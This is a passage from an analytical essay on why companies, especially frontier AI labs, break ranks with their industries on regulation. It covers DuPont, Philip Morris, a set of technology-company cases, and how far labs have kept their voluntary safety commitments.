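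Firms lobbied alone more often in industries where customers could not easily replace one company's product with another's. The share of lobbying they did alone was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher in these industries, or 18 to 28 points on the model's underlying scale, which ignores the limits at 0 and 100%. Firms also lobbied alone more in industries where the four largest companies produced more of the output.

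This fits poorly with Olson's theory of collective action, which implies that free riding should be greatest in industries with many competing firms. Bombardini and Trebbi explain it by what a firm would gain from a tariff on its own product alone. If customers can easily switch to another American company's version, the firm cannot raise its price much, so it works through the association to seek a tariff on the whole industry's products. A firm with a distinctive product can gain from a tariff on that product alone.

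*Political Cleavages within Industry* (In Song Kim, 2017) also found divisions within industries. Kim used lobbying disclosures to build a data set of all publicly traded American manufacturers. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products were distinctive. Competitors that sold only at home had more reason to want protection from imports, so an industry-wide association would struggle to represent both.

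Frontier AI has only a few large companies, which by this evidence should make individual lobbying more common. But many customers can switch between models fairly easily, which should make joint lobbying more attractive. Both studies concern trade in manufactured goods. A firm that lobbies alone may also want the same thing as its competitors, so the studies help explain which firms can do without an association more than which firms will oppose one.

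### Moral and commercial allies

The best-known account of how commercial and moral interests combine is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which the economist Bruce Yandle wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. His example is laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol while the bars are shut. The Baptists' cause also lets politicians present the law as purely in the public interest.

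In Massachusetts, advocacy groups worried about catastrophic risk are supporting the same evaluation rule as Anthropic, which may gain commercially from it. Anthropic might fit both of Yandle's roles, since its managers can believe in a rule that also helps the company. The theory explains why such coalitions succeed, but it does little to help predict the next dissenter, because almost every rule has a moral argument and somebody who profits. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle's 1999 paper, describes the theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

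### Founders, staff and owners

Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had left over disagreements about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Their beliefs are an obvious explanation for the company's later support of regulation, but those beliefs also made regulation easier to comply with. Founders who expect dangerous models will hire safety researchers and write risk reports early, so a law that later requires such reports adds little work for their company. An outsider who sees only the later decision to support the law may attribute it to self-interest when it resulted from the founders' long-held beliefs. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company may build up its safety work in the hope that regulation will reward it.

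Staff can influence a lab because skilled AI researchers are scarce and competitors are eager to hire them. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. Staff pressure does not always work, however. In 2026 Google reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work even though some of its employees were supporting Anthropic in court.

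Anthropic's corporate structure also makes costly dissent easier. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. Investors such as Amazon and Nvidia therefore cannot simply vote out directors who give up revenue for safety. This may help explain how Anthropic could oppose Nvidia over chip exports and turn down the Pentagon.

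The Trust cannot be the whole explanation, though. There is no public sign that the trustees decided on any of Anthropic's breaks, and the same structure was in place when the company drafted its weak federal bill. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, yet OpenAI has usually been closer to the rest of the industry. Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta and Elon Musk's ownership of Twitter protected them from other shareholders when they rejected European codes that their competitors signed. Insulation from investors seems to make it easier for a company to break ranks in either direction, and the direction depends on what its leaders believe.

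### A simple model of support

These explanations fit into one rule. A firm backs a measure if

*business gained from burdened rivals + reputation + conviction > its own cost*

Reputation covers goodwill from customers, staff and officials. Conviction is what the firm's leaders would give up for something they believe in. The cost includes complying with the measure and any retaliation for supporting it.

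Suppose a lab already does most of what a proposed law requires. Complying would cost it $2 million, but the law would also bring it $3 million in profit from business it wins from competitors that have more to change. The lab would gain $1 million overall, so commercial interest alone is enough to explain its support. Its leaders may also believe in the law, but the endorsement doesn't show that they do.

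Now suppose a stricter law would cost the lab 8 and still bring in only 3. If the lab supports this law, reputation and conviction together must be worth at least 5 to it. An observer therefore learns more about a firm when its dissent is expensive than when it costs little. The observer still cannot tell conviction from reputation unless something rules one of them out, as secrecy largely ruled out reputation in Yahoo's surveillance case.

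This calculation assumes that the lab's support decides whether the law passes, which it usually does not. If an endorsement raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, the lab's expected loss is a tenth of 5, or 0.5, which a little good publicity would offset. A company can endorse a very demanding bill with little expected loss, especially if it thinks the bill will fail, or pass regardless. Refusing a contract is different because the company's own decision causes the loss. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is therefore stronger evidence of conviction than its support for any bill, although the refusal also brought it new customers, and its leaders may have expected a milder response.

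### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont is a useful check on the model because historians know far more about its motives than about the labs'. DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks dangerous ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it resisted regulation for the next decade. In 1980 it helped organise a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* describes the group as a way to delay regulation and says DuPont suspended its research into alternatives once President Reagan took office.

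DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in September 1986. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), this was less of a break than it looked, because DuPont had waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position first. The real break came in March 1988, when a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within a week that it would phase out CFCs entirely. It acted without its competitors, and it worried the industrial customers that had been its political allies for years, because they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs.

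CFCs had become a poor business by then. Americans had stopped using them in spray cans, manufacturers had too much capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and smaller producers would find them hard to make. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were legal and plentiful. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. DuPont (1986) complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided enough incentive to develop them.

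DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Even if that is true, the company had considered those effects two years earlier, when it first turned to substitutes. Its scientists had also calculated in 1986 that growing production would damage the ozone layer. The new evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, while the prospect of profitable substitutes made acting much easier. In the model, DuPont's business gain was large enough to explain its support even if the company had little conviction.

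The result was good for the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that the 1987 Montreal Protocol began with a freeze on CFCs and cuts of 50% by mid-1999. Falkner (2005) considers that agreement only a partial solution and credits business with a key role in strengthening it. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont later encouraged American officials to move faster, and President Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. In 2022 scientists working for the United Nations estimated that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

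DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new chemical. A company that helps bring about a rule may not control how legislators and customers respond.

### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

Philip Morris had a similar commercial reason to break with its industry, but the benefit to the public is harder to measure. In the 1990s it joined other cigarette makers in suing to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power. Philip Morris then began to support a law granting that power, while its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, continued to oppose it.

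Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, and its Marlboro brand was by far the most popular. Limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win over Marlboro smokers, and a requirement for FDA review would slow down new products. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005) identifies further motives from internal company documents. The company's bad image was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. It hoped regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits.

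The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported the bill, much as Yandle's theory would suggest. President Obama signed it in June 2009. The law gave the FDA power over how companies make and market cigarettes, and banned fruit and sweet flavours. It exempted menthol and did not let the agency ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to less than 12% in 2022. But smoking had already been falling for decades, and taxes, smoke-free laws and e-cigarettes also contributed, so the law's effect is uncertain.

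Marlboro kept its lead. Philip Morris had supported the law, but in 2015 it joined its old opponents in suing the FDA over guidance that would have required the agency's approval for some changes to cigarette labels.

### Scoring the technology cases

DuPont and Philip Morris were both dominant firms that expected a rule to help them against competitors. The technology companies are more varied. The table scores 14 of their breaks on five factors that might have encouraged each one:

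- **Prior compliance:** the firm could carry out its position mostly by continuing what it already did.
- **Business model:** the way it made money made the position cheaper or more useful than it was for its peers.
- **Harm to rivals:** the outcome would have burdened its competitors more.
- **Staff pressure:** there is public evidence that employees pushed for the position.
- **Legal exposure:** lawsuits or possible liability gave the firm a reason to take it.

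| Break | Prior compliance | Business model | Harm to rivals | Staff pressure | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, call records | Yes | No | No | None known | Yes |
| Google, search subpoena | Yes | Yes | No | None known | No |
| Yahoo, secret surveillance case | Yes | No | No | None known | No |
| Twitter, surveillance reporting | Partly | Yes | No | None known | No |
| Apple, FBI | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
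| Apple, photo scanning | No | No | No | None known | No |
| Oracle, SESTA | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | No |
| Snap, KOSA | Partly | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Twitter, EU disinformation code | Yes | Partly | No | None known | No |
| Meta, EU AI code | Yes | Partly | No | None known | Yes |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Partly | None known | No |
| Anthropic, Massachusetts | Partly | Yes | Yes | None known | No |
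| Anthropic, Pentagon | Yes | No | No | None known | No |
| Anthropic, ITI exit | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | No |

These scores involve judgement. Meta gets a "Yes" for legal exposure because it said the European code created legal uncertainty for developers, and a "Partly" for its business model because it published open-weight models. Some Apple engineers told the New York Times that they might resign rather than write the FBI's software, but they said so after the company had refused to write it, so Apple gets a "Partly" for staff pressure.

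Prior compliance is the most common factor. In ten of the 14 cases, the company could largely carry on as before, and only Apple's photo scanning required something entirely new. A favourable business model is the next most common, with eight clear cases. Companies seem to break ranks more often to defend how they already work than to change it.

Harm to rivals appears only where a company supported a law that would bind others, as Oracle, Snap and Anthropic did, and not where a company refused a demand or left a code. This is partly because a company that refuses an order addressed to itself does not usually raise anyone else's costs. The best-developed economic theory therefore covers only some of the breaks. Staff pressure is hard to judge because employees may persuade their managers in private, so the lack of evidence for it in the table does not mean it was unimportant.

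The commercial explanations clearly do not fit Yahoo's case or Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon. Each company could keep its existing practice only by accepting heavy penalties, which its peers avoided by complying. Qwest might be a third case, although it had reason to fear breaking telecommunications law. Apple's photo-scanning plan is even harder to explain with these factors, since it went against the reputation for privacy that Apple had defended against the FBI five years earlier.

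### How far 14 cases can support a prediction

The table includes only companies that broke ranks, but testing whether a factor predicts dissent also requires knowing how common it is among companies that stayed quiet. If most quiet companies could also have continued their existing practices under the new rules, prior compliance would not distinguish them from the dissenters. SB 53 raises this problem because Anthropic's main competitors could also have carried on much as before, but did not endorse the bill. Kennard's study is stronger on this point because her data include thousands of firms that did not lobby for the climate bill.

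The sample is also small. A favourable business model appears clearly in eight of 14 cases, or 57%. Even if the cases were independent and randomly chosen, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 29% to 82%. They are not independent, because Anthropic accounts for four of them, Apple for two and Twitter for two. They are also not randomly chosen, because journalists and historians write more about a company that defies the government than about one that quietly declines to sign a letter. Dramatic and costly breaks are therefore probably more common in the table than in ordinary lobbying.

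Predicting which company will break ranks is most realistic for laws that would bind a whole industry. An observer can ask which company already does what the law requires and whether its competitors would have to spend much more to comply. The answer can change as companies adapt, as it did for Xcel. If Massachusetts passes its evaluation rule and OpenAI hires the staff and builds the systems to comply, OpenAI would have less reason to oppose the same rule in other states, and some reason to want it for competitors that operate only there.

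A company's response to a government demand aimed at it alone is much harder to predict, even from its past behavior. Yahoo gave in to the search subpoena but later fought the surveillance directives, while Google resisted the subpoena and years later reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

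## Did lone dissent lead to stronger or weaker protection?

A company that breaks ranks with its industry can affect a rule's wording and chance of passing, how companies behave, and how much harm people suffer. The effects often differ from one outcome to another, and the company's reasons for breaking ranks are not enough to tell whether anyone was safer afterwards.

FOSTA-SESTA passed easily and quickly changed how websites operated, but it did little for trafficking victims. Oracle's support for the bill was a success if judged by the vote alone. Apple's dispute with the FBI produced no statute or precedent, yet Apple never built the unlocking tool.

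California's SB 53 became law, but according to Anthropic it formalised practices that the company and many rivals already followed, so it may have changed their conduct little. The law might still stop a lab from dropping those practices later, though that benefit would be hard to observe.

Harm is the hardest of the three to measure for frontier AI laws, because these laws are meant to prevent rare disasters. If a law cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%, so 20 quiet years would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. Conduct is a better measure for now, meaning whether labs test more, delay risky releases or let outsiders check their work.

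### Would the rule have passed anyway?

A company has good reason to wait until a bill is likely to pass before endorsing it. It then earns the sponsors' goodwill at little risk and may win some changes to the wording. Historians have a similar argument about employers who backed parts of the New Deal. Some think these employers helped create the reforms, and others think they were adapting to reforms they could no longer stop.

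State legislators introduced 1,116 AI bills between 2020 and 2025, and 175 of them, about 16%, became law, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. That rate is a poor baseline for judging a company's influence if the company endorses only bills that were already likely to pass. Suppose a company endorsed ten bills, all of which had left committee with votes from both parties, and eight passed. Its support would look very powerful compared with the 16% rate. But if 75% of such bills pass anyway, the difference is five percentage points, which in ten bills could easily be luck.

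Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 in two stages in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*. They found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to getting a floor vote, while agreement between the parties was decisive for enactment. An endorsement could plausibly help a bill most at the committee stage, when few people are paying attention, but companies often speak up later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the last days of the session and left ITI months after House committees approved the chip bills.

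SB 53 also more likely resulted from the report by Newsom's expert group, which Wiener followed, than from lone dissent. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. Companies therefore had a chance to influence the ideas behind SB 53 six months before Anthropic endorsed it.

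Oracle backed SESTA earlier, about a month after senators introduced it. Its support could have helped the bill, but the final margins suggest the bill would have passed without it.

### What research on lobbying suggests

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1958 that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful, as Mizruchi (2007) recounts in *Power without Efficacy*. If Dahl was right, a single defection should weaken an industry's power.

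In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) studied lawmaking since the Second World War, using the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which business was united. He found that united business lost in Congress unless it had public support. The issues that unite companies, such as taxes, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media attention, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. An industry may therefore lose on a prominent issue whether or not one of its members breaks ranks.

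The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws fits Smith's account, as does a recent case in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia dropped a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from the industry and the White House. He then defeated a state senator backed by Leading the Future and planned to revive the bill, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.

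Other cases do not fit this pattern. In April 2026 technology companies and their associations quickly defeated a California bill by Wiener that would have stopped Apple and Google from favouring their own products in app stores and search results. Tech Newsday's *California “Based Act” fails after sweeping Big Tech lobbying effort* (2026) quoted him calling their campaign "a tidal wave lobbying effort". Counting bills passed and defeated also misses cases where an industry fails to stop a bill but gets much of it changed. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul signed a much narrower version of that act.

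Smith was also writing about issues that unite business as a whole. Frontier labs are one small industry, and the banks and hospitals that buy from them may want different rules.

The largest study of lobbying outcomes suggests that the dissenter's position matters less than which side wants change. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They asked each lobbyist for the latest federal issue he or she had worked on, so the sample included obscure issues as well as famous ones. They followed these 98 issues for four years. After two years, policy was unchanged on 68 issues. After four, it was unchanged on 58, modestly changed on 13 and significantly changed on 27.

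Money predicted the winner poorly. The side with more resources got what it wanted on 45% to 56% of issues, depending on the resource measured. This was partly because both sides usually had similar resources and businesses opposed each other on most issues. Policy changed on 5 of the 12 issues where supporters of change had a large advantage, and stayed the same on 6 of the 7 where defenders of the existing policy did. Money could still be harmful, since earlier lobbying had already shaped the policies that the winners were defending.

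The president mattered much more. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, a typical side defending an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. But presidents still lose, as Trump did after he urged Congress in November 2025 to block state AI laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

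These results suggest that Anthropic had an easier task in opposing the moratorium than a company asking for a new law would have. States could already regulate AI, so Anthropic was defending the status quo, while its peers needed Congress to change it. The study did not test whether a side does better when a member of the opposing industry joins it, so its results indicate a dissenter's odds of success but not how much the dissenter improves them.

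Research on AI law has mostly catalogued methods of influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, of whom 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named influence over academics. The experts worried about weak rules, no rules, and rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. A lab that sincerely dissents could cause the last problem if legislators adopted its priorities wholesale.

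*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 ways companies capture regulation and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common arguments for lighter rules were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake. A dissenting company can contradict the first two from experience. But this study relies on news reports and the interview study relies on expert opinion, and neither estimates how much any company changed a law.

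### How a dissenter can strengthen a rule

A company that already complies with a rule is good evidence against the common objection that nobody could. After Anthropic endorsed SB 53, trade associations could still object to the bill's fines and thresholds, but they could hardly claim that no frontier lab could meet its requirements. But one large lab's compliance doesn't show that a smaller developer could afford to comply, or that the rule does any good.

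A business ally also makes a vote easier for politicians who worry about seeming hostile to industry. Lobbyists seek out unexpected allies. In one of the cases that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, telephone companies fighting a 3% tax recruited dozens of citizens' groups because, as one lobbyist put it, "you have to put a human face on this". That campaign failed. In another case, drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over prices, jointly asked Congress to pay for medicine for people without adequate insurance, and they succeeded. Oracle and Snap gave the sponsors of SESTA and KOSA similar help, which can win attention without deciding the result.

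Legislators need technical advice too, and a company that could accept a bill has more reason to help make it workable than one that wants to defeat it. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 was specific enough for Wiener to use much of it. X helped the sponsors of KOSA rewrite their bill to protect lawful speech. But legislators may be unable to tell advice that improves a bill from advice that merely suits the adviser. Nine of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named information management as a channel of influence.

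A dissenting lab can also make the threat of a boycott less credible. If every lab kept its best models out of New York, as some critics of the RAISE Act predicted, New Yorkers would have no good substitute. A lab that stayed would win the others' customers, so leaving would cost those labs more and hurt the state less. The sponsor of the original RAISE Act could not point to such a lab.

### How a dissenter can weaken a rule

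Legislators often have to change a bill to win a company's support. Wiener loosened SB 1047 to meet Anthropic's objections, but Anthropic responded only with a cautious letter to the governor, who vetoed the bill.

A dissenting lab's proposal can also limit how strong regulation becomes. If the lab best known for wanting regulation asks for a certain amount, a legislator who wants more has to explain why that lab does not. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft federal bill would end up "forestalling stronger regulation in future". Mowshowitz objected to the company offering such a text as a template or anchor as late as September. The fear is reasonable, but there is no evidence yet that it has come true. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. The company promised revisions, and the stronger FRONTIER Act was still pending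 in early December.

Companies can steer a rule towards duties that suit them, as Meta reportedly tried to do by tying its position on KOSA to age checks by app stores. A useful test is whether the rule would require the dissenter to do anything new. SB 53 required little of Anthropic, while the Massachusetts evaluations would require more.

Finally, a government can discourage dissent by punishing a dissenter. Google reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms about two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But xAI had agreed before the designation, and Google might have signed anyway. Deterrence is hard to detect because companies rarely disclose that they chose to keep quiet.

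### The technology cases compared

The table covers 18 breaks. The last column shows how confident one can be that the break caused the results. If the rating applies to only one result, that result is named.

| Break | Direction | Result for the rule | Result for conduct | Confidence in the causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, call records | Stricter | None at the time | Qwest reportedly withheld its records; other carriers supplied theirs | Medium |
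| Google, search subpoena | Stricter | Court refused the demand for searches | Google supplied only web addresses; its rivals had already complied | High |
| Yahoo, secret surveillance case | Stricter | Precedent for the government | Yahoo complied | High |
| Twitter, surveillance reporting | Stricter | Twitter lost; Congress had separately narrowed the bands | Twitter could not publish exact figures | High for the defeat, low for the new bands |
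| Apple, FBI | Stricter | Case dropped without a precedent | Apple built no unlocking tool | High for the tool |
| Apple, photo scanning | Mixed | None | Apple dropped the plan; no large rival copied it | Low for rivals |
| Apple, British order | Stricter | Order reportedly narrowed to British users; case pending | Apple withdrew ADP in Britain | High for ADP, low for the narrowing |
| Oracle, SESTA | Stricter | Passed | Some sites closed or moved abroad | Low |
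| Snap, KOSA | Stricter | Passed the Senate in 2024; not law | None traceable to Snap's endorsement | Low |
| Twitter, EU disinformation code | Looser | Code continued; EU law still applied | Twitter dropped its commitments under the code | High for the commitments, low for content |
| Meta, US fact-checking | Looser | None | Fact-checkers' labels ended; slightly more abuse and violent content | High for the labels, medium for content |
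| Meta, EU AI code | Looser | Main rivals signed | No clear change | Low |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Stricter, after loosening the bill | Weakened, then vetoed | None | High for the amendments, low for the veto |
| Anthropic, moratorium | Stricter | Removed by 99 votes to 1 | States could keep enforcing their laws | Low |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | Stricter | Passed after many cuts | Mostly existing practice | Low |
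| Anthropic, Massachusetts | Stricter | In negotiation | None yet | Too early |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Stricter | Pentagon kept its terms | OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause | Medium for OpenAI's clause |
| Anthropic, ITI exit | Stricter | Chip bills advanced; not yet law | None yet | Low |

Fourteen of the breaks were on the stricter side. In seven of these, a company refused or fought a government's terms, and the effects are fairly easy to trace. Google, Apple and probably Qwest kept the government from getting something it wanted. Yahoo and Twitter lost in court. Apple protected its customers outside Britain but withdrew a security feature from its British customers. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts without changing the Pentagon's terms.

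In the other seven cases, a company took a side on legislation, but none of these breaks clearly caused a bill to pass or fail. The best-documented change to a bill's text is the loosening of SB 1047, which Anthropic helped bring about. Endorsements may still be worth having, since several could each raise a bill's chances by a few percentage points without a visible effect in any one case. But the record doesn't support crediting Anthropic with the passage of SB 53, or Oracle with that of FOSTA-SESTA.

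When a company broke ranks to weaken protection, the change took effect faster than when one tried to strengthen it, because the company didn't need a legislature or a judge to agree. Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking in the United States and then did so. Twitter dropped its commitments under the European disinformation code just as easily. The Digital Services Act still held Twitter to some of those commitments in Europe, but the United States had no similar law to make up for the loss of Facebook's fact-checking labels.

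A company can also weaken a code before refusing to sign it. In early 2025 Meta told European officials that the second draft of the EU's AI code was "regulatory overreach", according to *Coded for Privileged Access* by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argues that big technology companies succeeded in weakening the code. Meta then refused to sign it. If the group is right, Meta helped weaken a code that bound only its competitors, though its share of the responsibility is unclear because several companies were lobbying.

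### Does dissent work only when others follow?

Google's search case shows that lone dissent can lead to stronger protection. Google protected its users' searches even after three rivals had handed over their data. SB 53 also passed with Anthropic as the only leading lab in support.

Support from other companies does not guarantee success either. Microsoft and X endorsed KOSA within days of Snap, but the bill died in the House. The Internet Association came to support SESTA two months after Oracle did, but the resulting law did little to reduce trafficking. Apple's rivals backed it against the FBI, but the FBI then dropped the case because someone else had found a way into the phone.

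Whether the government can get what it wants from another company is a better predictor of a refusal's success. Only Apple could sign software for an iPhone, and only Google had its users' searches, so their refusals had force even without other companies' support. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a rival's model, so it needed only one willing supplier. If four labs each had an even chance of refusing a contract term and decided independently, the chance that all four refused would be one in 16. In practice the labs watched one another, and xAI's agreement a few days before the deadline had already weakened Anthropic's position.

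Laws are different because legislators don't need every company's consent. Illinois is the best evidence that a second supporter helps. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed yearly audits there, and the state wrote them into law. California had dropped audits from SB 53 the year before, when no leading lab was publicly defending them. But Illinois legislators also had California's and New York's laws to build on, and politicians had become more willing to regulate AI, so the two endorsements may not explain the difference.

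Whether other companies follow a dissenter matters most to the people who use those companies' products. Google's victory did not protect people who searched with AOL. OpenAI's March 2026 amendment, however, extended a surveillance limit similar to Anthropic's to OpenAI's models, at least on paper.

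## Have frontier labs kept the commitments they made together?

A promise that several labs make together can protect all their customers, which one lab's refusal to go along with the others usually cannot. Since 2023, the labs have made three main sets of safety promises: to the White House, at an international summit in Seoul, and under a European Union code of practice. Only the European code is backed by law, so the other two show what labs do when nobody can penalise them.

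### What the labs promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, which is known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
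- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy; and
- apply AI to major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a lab could argue that a new model was not advanced enough to count. The September version narrowed this loophole by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

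Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks and gives members a way to share information about risks, but joining it does not oblige a lab to hold back a dangerous model.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese lab Zhipu.ai and the French lab Mistral, agreed to them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy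 a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its list. But each company would set its own thresholds, so one that tolerated a lot of risk could still comply.

### How researchers scored the promises

Wang and colleagues did the most detailed study of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

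| Company | Indicators met | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

The six Forum members had the six highest scores, but this does not show that the Forum improved their conduct. They are among the largest AI developers, with the most staff to test models and write reports. Apple also had only five months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

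The scores varied more by promise than by company. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

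A company that scored zero in this study may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and a lab has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. In other respects, the scoring was lenient. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also could not tell how much of this work the companies would have done without the commitments.

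The best recent assessment of the Seoul promises is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so about eight of the 20 signatories apparently had not, ten months after the deadline. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

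These low scores alone do not show that the companies broke their promises, because none of them agreed in Seoul to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. But the signatories did promise to define how much risk they would tolerate, and this was one of the weakest areas. All 12 scored below 25% on it, and their thresholds often depended on undefined words such as "severe". Most also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when they wrote about major steps like pausing development. Because the wording is so vague, outsiders who can check that such a document exists will still struggle to show that a company has broken it.

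### Late reports and missed deadlines

At Britain's first AI safety summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. But anyone could already use the model before the card came out, so the public lacked the report when it was most useful. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

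OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, but it shows how much the commitments depend on each lab's own judgement of which models are frontier models.

xAI, another Seoul signatory, published only a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months. It missed that date in May without publicly acknowledging it. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, with no safety report. It published both the final framework and a report on Grok 4 in late August. xAI therefore kept its promise to publish a framework, but about six months late.

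Testing by governments has become more common since then. In June 2026, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review. Meta broke ranks on the side of looser regulation, and the pressure to agree came from the Trump administration rather than from the other labs.

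### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

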